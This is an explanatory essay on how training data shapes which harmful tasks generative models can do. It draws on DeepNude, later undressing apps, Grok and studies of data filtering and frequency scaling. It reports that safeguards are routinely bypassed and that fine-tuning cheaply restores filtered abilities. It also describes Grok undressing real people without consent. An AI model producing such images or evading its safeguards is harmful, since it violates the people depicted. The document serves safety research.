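# How training data shapes which harmful tasks a generative model can do

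## Capability, willingness and training data

In June 2019 an anonymous programmer released an app that turned photos of clothed women into realistic fake nudes. Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* reported that when journalists tested the app on a photo of a man, it replaced his trousers with female genitals.

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or molecular sequences after learning from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes current systems as "jagged", meaning that they do well on some very hard benchmarks, fail at some basic tasks, and do worse in languages that are rarer in their training data. A model's strengths and weaknesses across tasks, including harmful ones, make up its capability profile. A natural explanation for this profile is that a model learns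 to do the tasks demonstrated in its training data. If that is right, developers can limit misuse before a model exists by leaving the relevant data out.

### How a generative model learns

Most generative models learn to predict which outputs are likely for a given input. For a language model, the input is the text so far and the output is the next token (a word or a piece of one). An image generator turns a caption into a picture, and an image-to-image model turns one picture into another. A model's weights, or parameters, are the many adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training means going through examples, measuring the error in the model's predictions, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error.

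The measure of wrongness is the prediction loss. For a language model it is usually

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. A token to which the model gave one chance in a thousand costs about 6.9.

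The loss is an average over the examples in the training set, so a pattern affects the weights each time it occurs there and has no effect if it never occurs. (Image models often use other losses, but these also depend only on those examples.) Given an unfamiliar input, the model still produces an output, based on what it learned from the most similar training examples. A model trained only on images of women's bodies will therefore base its output on women's bodies, whatever the input.

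A generative model can sometimes produce a combination it never saw in training if it saw the parts separately. For example, a model trained on examples of red cars and blue chairs may well be able to produce a red chair. This is called compositional generalisation, and it means that a task's absence from the training data does not prove that a model can't do it.

Developers train large models in stages. The first and largest is pretraining on broad data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then turn the pretrained model into a product through post-training, which includes training it to imitate good answers, rewarding it for success on chosen tasks, and teaching it which requests to decline. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing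 model on a smaller, chosen dataset, and anyone who has the model's weights can do it.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and change them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that a developer who releases weights cannot recall the copies or watch how people use them, and that users can easily switch off any filter shipped alongside the model. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which is a major reason for the interest in choosing the training data.

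### Able and willing

A model's capability is what it can do when prompted or otherwise elicited competently. Its willingness is whether it complies with a request. A model can have either one without the other.

A commercial chatbot that declines to help with a crime is usually still capable of helping. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 production systems. Refusal training changes which requests get an answer but, as Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, it does not remove the ability from the underlying model, and a cleverly worded request or a little fine-tuning can elicit it.

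Rathi and Radford also tested the opposite case by training language models on web text with the medical passages removed, then giving the largest ones ordinary chat training. These models answered common health questions but almost always used the medical terms wrongly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The undressing application failed in the same way, accepting the man's photograph but producing a wrong result.

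Evaluators who want to measure capability must therefore first remove the effect of willingness. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing a "pre-mitigation" model, which has no safety measures, refuses nothing and should be at least roughly as capable as the released version. A developer that trained refusals in together with everything else has no such model and must make a "helpful-only" one. Without it, a low score on a test of a dangerous skill may mostly reflect refusals.

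### What "in the training data" means

Training-data composition includes whether a topic appears in the data, how often it appears, the quality of that material, and what labels or pairings it has.

Even the simplest question, whether a subject is present in the training data, is hard to answer. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in those documents. Someone checking the list of documents would have concluded that they contained no French.

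Frequency is how often the material appears, and quality is whether an example contains what the task requires. Material can be frequent but low in quality. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. They checked 300 of these matches by hand and found that a third held enough information to answer the question and another 27% held something relevant. The rest only contained both names. A raw count of documents about a harmful subject presumably also overstates how many contain what a task requires.

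Labels are the captions or tags that tie an example to a description. An image model trained on ten thousand uncaptioned photographs of herons might learn what herons look like but still be unable to produce one when a user types "heron".

Pairing refers to which things appear together in the training data. An image-to-image model might learn from pairs of images showing the same street by day and by night, although some methods work with two unmatched collections. In text, a profession can be paired with a gendered pronoun. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took documents that mention professions with a gender stereotype, swapped the gender of the stereotypical pronouns, and repeated the stretch of pretraining that included those documents. The professions and nearly all the other words stayed the same, but the model's bias shrank, measured as the gap in accuracy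 between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it.

### Three claims

The claim that training data explains what models can be misused for can mean at least three things, ordered here from weakest to strongest. People often treat evidence for a weaker version as evidence for a stronger one.

The frequency claim is that models perform better on tasks that appear more often in their training data. It would be wrong if models did no better on tasks with more training examples than on equally difficult tasks with fewer, or if adding examples made no difference. The claim leaves open how much performance improves with more examples, and whether performance is zero without any.

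The profile claim is that training data mostly determines which harmful tasks a model can do. This is testable only if "data" means material that shows or discusses the harmful task itself. If it means everything the model trained on, including general prose and arithmetic, no experiment could count against the claim. Under the narrower meaning, the claim would be false if a model that never saw material about the task performed nearly as well as one that did, or if models with the same data had widely different profiles because of their size or training method.

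Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, which supports the claim that training data shapes which harmful tasks a model can do. But they list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that passes a filter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. This complicates the claim, because a model that practises writing software for months might gain skills useful for break-ins without training on examples of them.

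The removal claim, the one with practical consequences, is that removing data weakens a chosen misuse and little else. Data filtering removes chosen material before a model trains. The abilities a filter should weaken make up the forget domain, and those it should leave intact make up the retain domain. For Rathi and Radford, medicine was the forget domain, and the retain domain included neighbouring biology. The claim fails if the forget-domain ability survives, if retain-domain abilities weaken too, or if the removal isn't durable. Durability is the effort or computing it takes to restore what filtering removed. The standard for it should probably be high, because even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues note.

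Even if training data determines a model's harmful abilities, filtering that data may not remove them. The filter may miss harmful material, the model may be able to gain the same ability in several ways, or attackers and defenders may learn from the same pages. Casper and colleagues suggest in their survey that filtering is more durable for whole scientific fields than for toxicity or narrow topics. They leave open whether it can separate offensive hacking from cyber defence.

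### Ranking the evidence

The weakest evidence is an observed asymmetry, where a system does one task well and a similar task badly, and the training data seems to match. The undressing application is an example. The match is suggestive, but the two tasks also differ in many other ways. The failed task may be harder, or the maker may have tuned and tested only the task that customers would pay for. With a chatbot, refusals may explain part of the failure.

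A correlation between how often information appears in the training data and how well a model performs is better evidence, because it covers many tasks and tests a graded prediction. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its pretraining data contained roughly ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained ten thousand. Questions about obscure things might simply be harder, so they compared the results with those of human annotators, who were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it is limited because the annotators had the background text in front of them and the pages on rarer subjects were shorter.

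Comparing models from different developers does not solve the problem either. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the same trivia questions by how many relevant documents they had in each of five large datasets, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Information that is rare in one dataset tends to be rare in the others, so there are few natural experiments.

A controlled comparison creates the missing variation. Researchers train two models alike except for the data in question, one on dataset $D$ and the other on an altered dataset $D'$, and compare their scores $F$ on the task:

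$$\text{effect} = F(M_D) - F(M_{D'}).$$

Task difficulty, model size and training method are the same on both sides of the comparison, so they cannot explain the difference. In the two weaker kinds of evidence, those factors can vary along with the data, and no amount of further observation is guaranteed to separate their effects. Nadkarni and colleagues therefore define a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data. This definition does not require the data to be the only cause or performance to fall to zero.

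Training two models that differ only in their data takes some care. Kandpal and colleagues followed up their correlational finding by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. But the removed documents made up about 30% of the dataset, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. They looked only at the questions whose documents they had removed, and those results alone cannot separate the effect of losing relevant documents from the general decline.

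Nadkarni and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment. They restarted the open model OLMo 2 from saved points in its pretraining and replaced the relevant documents with unrelated ones, so that the amount of training stayed constant. They also tracked facts they had not targeted, as a control, and ran each condition five times because identical runs gave slightly different results. Accuracy on the control facts barely changed. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell when they replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. To suppress the learning entirely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either half, which was between 17% and 44% of the data in that stretch of training. This shows that the documents cause the learning, which supports the frequency claim.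 The results also give reason for caution about the removal claim, because replacing only the documents that mentioned both halves left much of the knowledge in place, and suppressing the learning entirely meant replacing a large share of the data.

One way to rule out other sources of a model's knowledge is to invent the facts it learns. *LECAT* (2026) describes a small, 68-million-parameter model trained from scratch on synthetic text, with made-up facts inserted at a fixed rate. One of these facts is that creatures called valins are poor, which the model could not have learned from a stray web page.

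Experiments of this quality are rare because pretraining is expensive. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) proposes spreading the cost by running several experiments in a single training run. It tested this with ten experiments, which altered 1.8% of the data in total, and found negligible interference between them. The largest model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Casper and colleagues complain that developers of large commercial systems often do not publish even how much data they filtered out, which leaves outsiders with only asymmetries and correlations as evidence.

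Filtering is also hard to test on small models, because they are too weak at most dangerous tasks for it to visibly reduce their ability. Rathi and Radford chose medicine for this reason. It is a proxy task, a harmless or measurable task that stands in for a harmful one, and applying the results to weapons or hacking assumes that filtering would work similarly there.

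## Undressing tools that work on women and fail on men

DeepNude, an undressing app released in June 2019, is probably the clearest case of a harmful tool failing at a task because of a gap in its training data. Its programmer, who went by Alberto, told Vice that he had trained it on more than 10,000 nude photographs of women. He said it only worked on women because nude pictures of them are easier to find online, and that he hoped to make a male version. He withdrew the app four days after launching it.

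### Why a man's photograph came out female

Alberto built DeepNude on pix2pix, an open-source image-to-image method that researchers at Berkeley had released in 2017. Pix2pix trains two networks against each other. A generator $G$ turns an input picture $x$ into a new picture $G(x)$. A discriminator $D$ receives the input together with either the generator's picture or the real target picture $y$, and estimates the probability that it has the real one. In the standard form of the method, training looks for

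$$G^* = \arg\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log\big(1-D(x,G(x))\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\lVert y-G(x)\rVert_1\big].$$

The first two terms are high when the discriminator can tell real pictures from generated ones, so the generator improves by producing pictures that pass for real. The last term is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the generated picture and the real one, weighted by $\lambda$. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training examples.

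Every nude in DeepNude's training set was of a woman, so all of these loss terms pushed the generator towards female anatomy. If it had drawn a male body during training, the discriminator could easily have classified the image as fake, and the pixel difference would have been large. The generator also never learned to adjust its output for men, because cues such as a beard or a flat chest never changed the correct output during training.

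A harmless example is a network trained to restore blanked-out muzzles in photographs of cats. Given a dog with its muzzle blanked out, it would probably draw a cat's muzzle in the dog's colours and under the right lighting. It would have learned to match colour and lighting because they varied in its training pictures, but not species, because every picture showed a cat.

DeepNude's other failures fit this account. Vice's journalists got the best results from high-resolution swimsuit photographs and the worst from odd angles, unusual lighting and unusual clothing. A picture of the cartoon character Jessica Rabbit came out as a distorted blob. (Swimsuit photographs also leave less for a network to invent, so their success isn't purely a matter of resemblance to the training data.)

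DeepNude is better evidence than most observed asymmetries. Refusals can't explain the failure, because the app did produce a picture of the man. The maker said what was in the training set, and the way the method works predicts the specific error. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an early study of the app that gave the same explanation. Vice didn't have a second version of DeepNude, trained on men as well, to compare with the first.

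### The same asymmetry in later tools

Most later undressing tools also focused on women. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) examined 20 undressing websites in July 2024 and found that 19 specialised in women. Fourteen mentioned only women or girls in their text. The researchers uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to give such operators pictures of people, so their figures describe what the sites advertised. The sites may not be fully independent, because five sold other businesses access to their model and some of the other sites may have been customers.

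*There Are No Limits!* (Williams, 2025) compared the features of 29 undressing apps and found that all of them could produce sexual images of women, while 12 could also produce sexual images of men. *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps* (Bernard, 2025) reports that when an app did not support men, it added female sex characteristics to a man's photograph. So the error that Vice found in 2019 was still common six years later. One app that did support men listed the feature under "gay section", presumably because its maker assumed all the users were men.

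Williams attributes the failures to models trained mainly on women's bodies. This is plausible, but Williams seems to have inferred it from how the apps behave. If so, the failures aren't independent evidence that the training data caused them.

The inference is also riskier for a recent app than it was for DeepNude. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), which identified 181 undressing websites, explains that these tools typically build on general image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. Both are open-weight models pretrained on huge collections of captioned web images, which surely include nude men. If an app built on one of these models still gives a man female anatomy, the cause is probably not a lack of nude men in the base model's training data. The maker may have fine-tuned the model on women until it drew little else. Or the app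 may send a hidden instruction describing a woman with every photograph, which could produce the same error even if the model can draw nude men. Someone who sees only the output can't tell which explanation is correct.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied a different kind of tool, image models modified to draw one particular real person. On the model-sharing site Civitai, they counted 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in total. They then examined variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, and found 2,083 meant to depict identifiable people. Judging by names, 2,008 of these (96.4%) depicted women, 74 depicted men and one depicted a non-binary person.

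That 96% reflects what people chose to make, not what the models are good at. Someone made each variant by fine-tuning a general model on pictures of the person it depicts. The 74 variants of men came from the same two model families as the rest. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so their study contains no evidence that the male variants work any worse.

### The argument from data

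Set out in full, the case that training data explains the asymmetry goes roughly like this:

1. An image model draws a kind of body well only if it has trained on pictures of that kind of body.
2. Image collections from the web contain more nude and sexualised pictures of women than of men.
3. Undressing tools learn from these collections, either directly or through a general model.
4. Therefore undressing tools work better on women.

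DeepNude supports the first premise for a tool trained on no pictures of men. The premise is less certain for a model with broad training, because compositional generalisation might let it draw a nude man after seeing only statues, medical drawings and men in swimwear.

A good deal of evidence supports the second premise, but most of it is indirect. Ding and colleagues list three large image collections (LAION-400M, LAION-5B and ImageNet) in which researchers have found pornography, intimate images published without consent or images of child abuse. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) traces concern about the LAION collections to 2021 work by Birhane and colleagues. LAION later withdrew, cleaned and re-released its data. But finding pornography in a collection doesn't establish how much of it shows women and how much shows men.

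Newer studies mostly measure what models produce. Hawkins and colleagues cite work by Hao and colleagues in which image generators sexualised people who looked female more often than people who looked male. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded standalone models on Civitai and two original Stable Diffusion models with just the word "woman" or "man", using identical settings. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. This bias was weaker in the original models than in the popular derivatives, so some of it was probably there after pretraining, and fine-tuning added to it.

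This small test measured what a model draws by default from a one-word prompt, rather than what it can draw when someone asks for something specific. A model that puts every "man" in a suit may still be able to draw a nude man on request. The test supports the idea that the data is skewed, but not the conclusion about capability.

Wagner and Cetinic also estimated the gender of about 29,000 people in a sample of pictures that users had generated and posted on Civitai. Women outnumbered men by 6.24 to 1, but the ratings of their pictures differed much less. About 85% of the pictures of women had some adult rating (anything above the mildest level), compared with about 74% of the pictures of men. Even that gap may be partly an artefact, because the automatic classifiers that help assign such ratings wrongly flag women more often than men.

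Wagner and Cetinic's most direct evidence about training data concerns image captions. People who fine-tune these models usually let software caption their pictures, and much of that software took its vocabulary from an anime image board with many sexual tags. Among the popular models whose training captions Wagner and Cetinic could extract, about half had at least one tag from the board's sexual category. Someone using this software for an innocent project could end up with sexual labels in the training set.

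The third premise, that tools learn from web collections, is only partly true. Alberto put together his own training set. According to Ding and colleagues, the makers of early face-swap tools did something similar, combining public collections of faces with hand-picked sexual material that mostly showed women. When makers pick the data, the mix of images on the web affects how much work it takes to collect the pictures, but it doesn't determine which pictures they look for.

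### Does demand choose the data?

Perhaps the tools work on women because customers want nude images of women, and the training data is skewed toward women for the same reason. Alberto may well be right that nude pictures of women are easier to find, but 10,000 photographs is a small number by the standards of the web, and a determined programmer could probably have found as many of men. He also told Vice that he released DeepNude after failed start-ups and money problems, wondering whether he could earn something from it. A male version would have taken more work, and he may have expected far fewer people to buy it.

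Later evidence also suggests that low demand helps explain why few tools work on men. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that sites presenting themselves as undressing tools often marketed explicitly to men, with phrases like "any woman" and "ex-girlfriends". The 12 apps in Williams's study that handle men show that makers can add the feature when they want to. In Hawkins and colleagues' sample, variants depicting men made up 3.6% of the models but only 1.6% of the downloads on Civitai. If many people wanted tools for men but couldn't find them, one would expect the few that existed to be unusually popular.

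*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied an anonymous message board where users request sexual images and other users make them. It identified 24,105 sexual images and videos there over 41 days in early 2026. The fine-tuned models that users shared on the board overwhelmingly depicted female celebrities. A small group of active producers made much of the content, and their activity drew more requests, so supply and demand seem to influence each other.

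Demand and data can both explain why a tool like DeepNude works on women and fails on men. Demand, along with the difficulty of collecting pictures, influenced what Alberto put in the training set, and the training set determined what the network could draw. A large public collection of male nudes would help show which matters more. If the shortage of such pictures online is the main obstacle, tools that work on men should soon follow. If the main obstacle is a lack of customers, the collection would change little. By the same reasoning, removing nude women from a general model's training data would not remove the commercial motives for adding them back through fine-tuning.

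Counts of abusive images are a poor guide to capability for this reason. For subjects of sex $s$, the number of images that people end up with is roughly

$$N_s = R_s \times w_s \times c_s,$$

where $R_s$ is the number of requests, $w_s$ is the share of requests that the system lets through (willingness, including any outside filters) and $c_s$ is the share of those that come out as the user wanted (capability). DeepNude let everything through and had a $c_s$ of about zero for men. A tally of images or models in circulation gives only $N_s$, and a large gap between women and men in $N_s$ could come from any of the three factors.

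### Grok and the reversed asymmetry

Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, shows how much the share of requests a model lets through can matter. Starting in late December 2025, X users flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

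The company restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026 and announced a block on undressing edits on 14 January. As Matthews (2026) reported in the Washington Times, X said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear through Grok on X "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The announcement did not mention the separate Grok website, where a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics could still produce nudity. A block that depends on the user's country and website does not change what the model can do.

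A male reporter at The Verge tried Grok on photographs of himself. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026), it removed his clothes, put him in bikinis and sexual poses, and added genitals he had not asked for. Grok did this in the app, on X and on the website, which didn't require an account. ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026) adds that Grok had stopped undressing women in some cases, but the limits did not apply consistently to men.

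This reverses DeepNude's asymmetry, and a lack of training data can't explain it, because the system had produced more than a million sexualised images of women only weeks earlier. It could evidently produce such images of both sexes, but the requests it allowed had changed.

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the headlines suggest. The Verge's test involved one man and no women, and Engadget wrote only that Grok had "maybe" stopped undressing women. In a larger Reuters test, six male and three female reporters submitted photographs of themselves, and Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, the news site dev.ua reported. That total combines men and women, so it is little help in comparing the sexes, but it does show that the new limits often failed in their first days. By late March, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue judged that Grok appeared to have stopped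 producing the images of women that users were requesting. People kept asking, in more than 33,000 posts in February and 15,000 in March. That was far below the peak around New Year, but it suggests that a good part of the demand doesn't depend on the tool working.

It is unclear why the limits would protect women better than men. X's announcement referred to "real people" and made no distinction by sex, and xAI answered Reuters' questions with a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies". The company may have concentrated on the kind of request that had caused the outrage, or the difference may be unintended. If classifiers for explicit images flag women more readily than men, as Wagner and Cetinic note, a filter built on such a classifier would block more pictures of women. In that case, the filter's training data, not the image generator's, would be part of the explanation.

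Other chatbots also refuse some edits for reasons that have little to do with capability. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes tests that the Guardian published in October 2026, using an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. ChatGPT and Grok both removed the hijab when asked but declined to remove a woman's dress. Grok then offered a "less explicit version", which could have meant replacing the dress with underwear. ChatGPT said that removing a dress would expose the body, while removing a hijab only changes a head covering. A tester who recorded only whether each edit succeeded might mistake these refusals for an inability to edit dresses.

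### Narrow tools and general models

DeepNude is good evidence that missing training data can leave a tool unable to do a task, at least when the tool is narrow. It had one task and one small training set, and it took no written instructions, so it had no other way to learn about male bodies. Someone who knew what was in the training set could have predicted that the app would fail on men before running it.

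That kind of prediction is much harder to make about a general image model. Such a model trains on captioned pictures of all kinds, and it may have learned about male bodies from pictures that nobody would think to count as relevant. Grok's maker doesn't seem to have needed a special collection of pictures of undressed men for Grok to undress a man. The mix of training data still appears to influence what such a model draws by default, and it may well affect quality too, but the studies of undressing tools don't isolate that effect. Isolating it would take a controlled comparison that varied only the number of pictures of men in the training data, with the models tested with their safeguards off. It would be better to run the comparison on a harmless proxy task, such as changing the colour of people's coats.

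DeepNude is also an extreme case, trained on more than 10,000 photographs of women and apparently none of men. We can't infer from it whether a hundred photographs of men would have been enough to make the tool work on men, or thousands.

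## How often something must appear in the training data

Researchers have mostly used harmless subjects, such as birds, paintings and trivia, to measure how many examples a model needs. Performance usually rises with the logarithm of the number of examples, so going from a hundred examples to a thousand helps about as much as going from a thousand to ten thousand.

### The log-linear relation

The best-known evidence for image models comes from Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects but also scenes and activities, from 27 standard tests and counted how often each appeared in five collections of captioned images. They counted an image only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging program detected it. They then tested 10 versions of CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text,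 and 24 models that generate images.

Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of frequency, for both kinds of model and every collection. The main measure for the generators was how attractive the pictures looked rather than whether they showed the right thing, but Udandarao and colleagues report similar trends in how well the pictures matched their prompts. They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

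Kandpal and colleagues had found a similar pattern in language models two years earlier. BLOOM's trivia accuracy rose by about ten points, on average, for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was also over four times as accurate as the smallest. But the researchers estimated that a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM, to do well on rare facts. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of later work, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that failures on rare knowledge persist even though larger models do better on average.

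### Why removing most of the examples does little

The log-linear relation is

$$\text{score} = a + b\,\log_{10} f,$$

where $f$ is the number of examples, $a$ is the score with a single example and $b$ is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. Suppose that $a = 10$ and $b = 12$. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the table.) A filter then removes 90% of the examples of two concepts, one common and one rare.

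| | Examples before | Score before | Examples after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common concept | 100,000 | 70 | 10,000 | 58 |
| Rare concept | 1,000 | 46 | 100 | 34 |

Both concepts lose 12 points, although the filter removed 90,000 examples of one and only 900 of the other. Dividing $f$ by ten lowers $\log_{10} f$ by one, so the loss is always $b$ points. After filtering, the common concept still has ten times as many examples as the rare one had before filtering.

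Removing 99% of the examples would lower the score by 24 points. The filter would have to remove all but about 120 of the 100,000 examples to halve the common concept's score from 70 to 35. The formula doesn't apply when a filter removes every example, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### Curves and thresholds

Scores have a maximum, so the straight line must eventually level off. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 language models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and relevant. They couldn't see the models' training data, so they estimated each topic's frequency from the number of scholarly works about it. The largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which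 has 32 works.

For 16 models of known size, the best fit was an S-shaped curve:

$$q = \sigma\big(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the references, $P$ is the model's size in billions of parameters and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. The curve is steepest in the middle and flattens at both ends. If the relation were entirely causal, removing 90% of a topic's material would lower a score of 50 out of 100 by about 11 points, but a score of 90 by only 5 and a score of 10 by only 3. Partial removal would therefore have little effect on topics where the model already scored very high.

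Where quality is lowest, models mostly fill in templates. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same 1971 book with different years. Model size explained 42% of the variation in quality and topic frequency another 18%, leaving 40% unexplained.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that learning does not always follow a smooth curve. They mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text and trained models on the mixture. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when the biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, a 70-million-parameter model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. Their explanation is that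 a small model has limited capacity, which training fills with whatever reduces the average loss most, and this includes the biographies only when they are common enough.

Near such a threshold, filtering out a modest share of the material could eliminate an ability almost completely. But larger models had lower thresholds, so a filter that works on a small test model might fail on a large one. The material tested in these experiments also made up a much larger share of the training data than any dangerous subject is likely to, although Gu and colleagues found the same relation between threshold and model size for real facts from Wikipedia.

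Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, found that three versions of Stable Diffusion began to imitate a style or face recognisably after about 200 to 600 images of it in the training data. They compared hundreds of artists and public figures who appeared in that data at different frequencies. A more direct method would be to train many models, each with a different number of pictures by one artist, but they estimated that this could cost $10 million for a single artist.

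This suggests that a few hundred pictures may be enough for a general image model to learn a new variation on something familiar. The estimate doesn't apply to DeepNude, which wasn't first trained on billions of other pictures.

Facts in language models seem to need more repetition. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one simple calculation inside the model could map, say, each country to its capital. Such a calculation worked reliably once the two halves of a fact had appeared together about 1,000 to 4,000 times on average, depending on the model. It made no difference whether those appearances came early or late in training.

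### Learning from traces

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the standard example of a model learning from very little data. Radford, Wu and colleagues deliberately removed non-English web pages from its training data, as they describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. A language detector later found about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes, or one part in 4,000. Some of the French had an English translation next to it.

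Even so, GPT-2 could translate a little. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, it scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than translating word by word with an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, where its strong English helped. At the time, the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5.

These results are compatible with the log-linear relation, in which the earliest examples add the most. Going from one example to ten raises the score by as many points as going from 10,000 to 100,000. A model can therefore gain a weak ability from very few examples, but a strong one usually takes far more data.

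GPT-2 was not unusual. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, examined six collections of supposedly English text. Less than 1% of the text was in other languages, but that still came to hundreds of millions of tokens in the larger collections. One of these had already gone through a language filter. Models trained on the collections could label parts of speech in dozens of other languages, and the RoBERTa models in particular did better in languages that had more text in the training data.

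The first difficulty for a filter is scale. If a subject appears in a million passages, a filter that catches 99% of them still leaves 10,000. In the worked example, that would mean a loss of 24 points. Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubt that anyone can remove all the foreign-language text from a large web collection, and languages are probably easier to recognise than dangerous knowledge.

The relevant material may also appear inside harmless documents, as French did in GPT-2's training data. A filter that works on whole pages must either keep that material or discard the rest of the page with it, which is why Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens. A stricter filter will also remove more harmless text by mistake. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer checked 200 lines that their classifier had flagged as foreign in a collection of stories, about a quarter were entirely English, many of them snippets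 of dialogue.

Testers who use only a standard prompt can also underestimate an ability that a model has learned from traces in its training data. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) studied PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, whose developers had not deliberately given it translation examples. They found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in its training data, along with the labels that web pages used to introduce them. When they prompted PaLM with language names written in the languages themselves ("Français" instead of the standard "French"), its translations out of English improved by 14 points on a 100-point scale.

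### What else changes with frequency

Concepts that appear often usually have other advantages. They may have better documents and captions, more duplicate copies, and more related material that teaches the same skill. A correlation between frequency and performance includes the effects of these advantages.

Related material shows why this matters for filtering. Suppose that the score depends both on $f$, the number of direct examples, and on $r$, the amount of related material:

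$$\text{score} = a + b\,\log_{10} f + c\,\log_{10} r.$$

If concepts with ten times as many direct examples also have ten times as much related material, the measured slope will be $b + c$. Of the 12 points in the worked example, 4 might come from direct examples and 8 from related material. A filter that removed 90% of the direct examples and nothing else would then lower performance by only 4 points. Studying more concepts wouldn't separate the two effects as long as $f$ and $r$ always rose together, because every split of the 12 points would fit the data equally well.

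Across 44 languages in PaLM's training data, Briakou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the amount of ordinary text in a language and the amount of translated text. If PaLM translates French better than Nepali, the reason could therefore be that its training data contained more French translations or that it contained more French overall.

Experiments that remove one kind of data can distinguish between the two explanations. Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM without the translated pairs. A one-billion-parameter model lost 7.4 BLEU points on average when translating from common languages into English, while an eight-billion-parameter model lost only about 2 to 3. The larger model seems to have relied more on other text.

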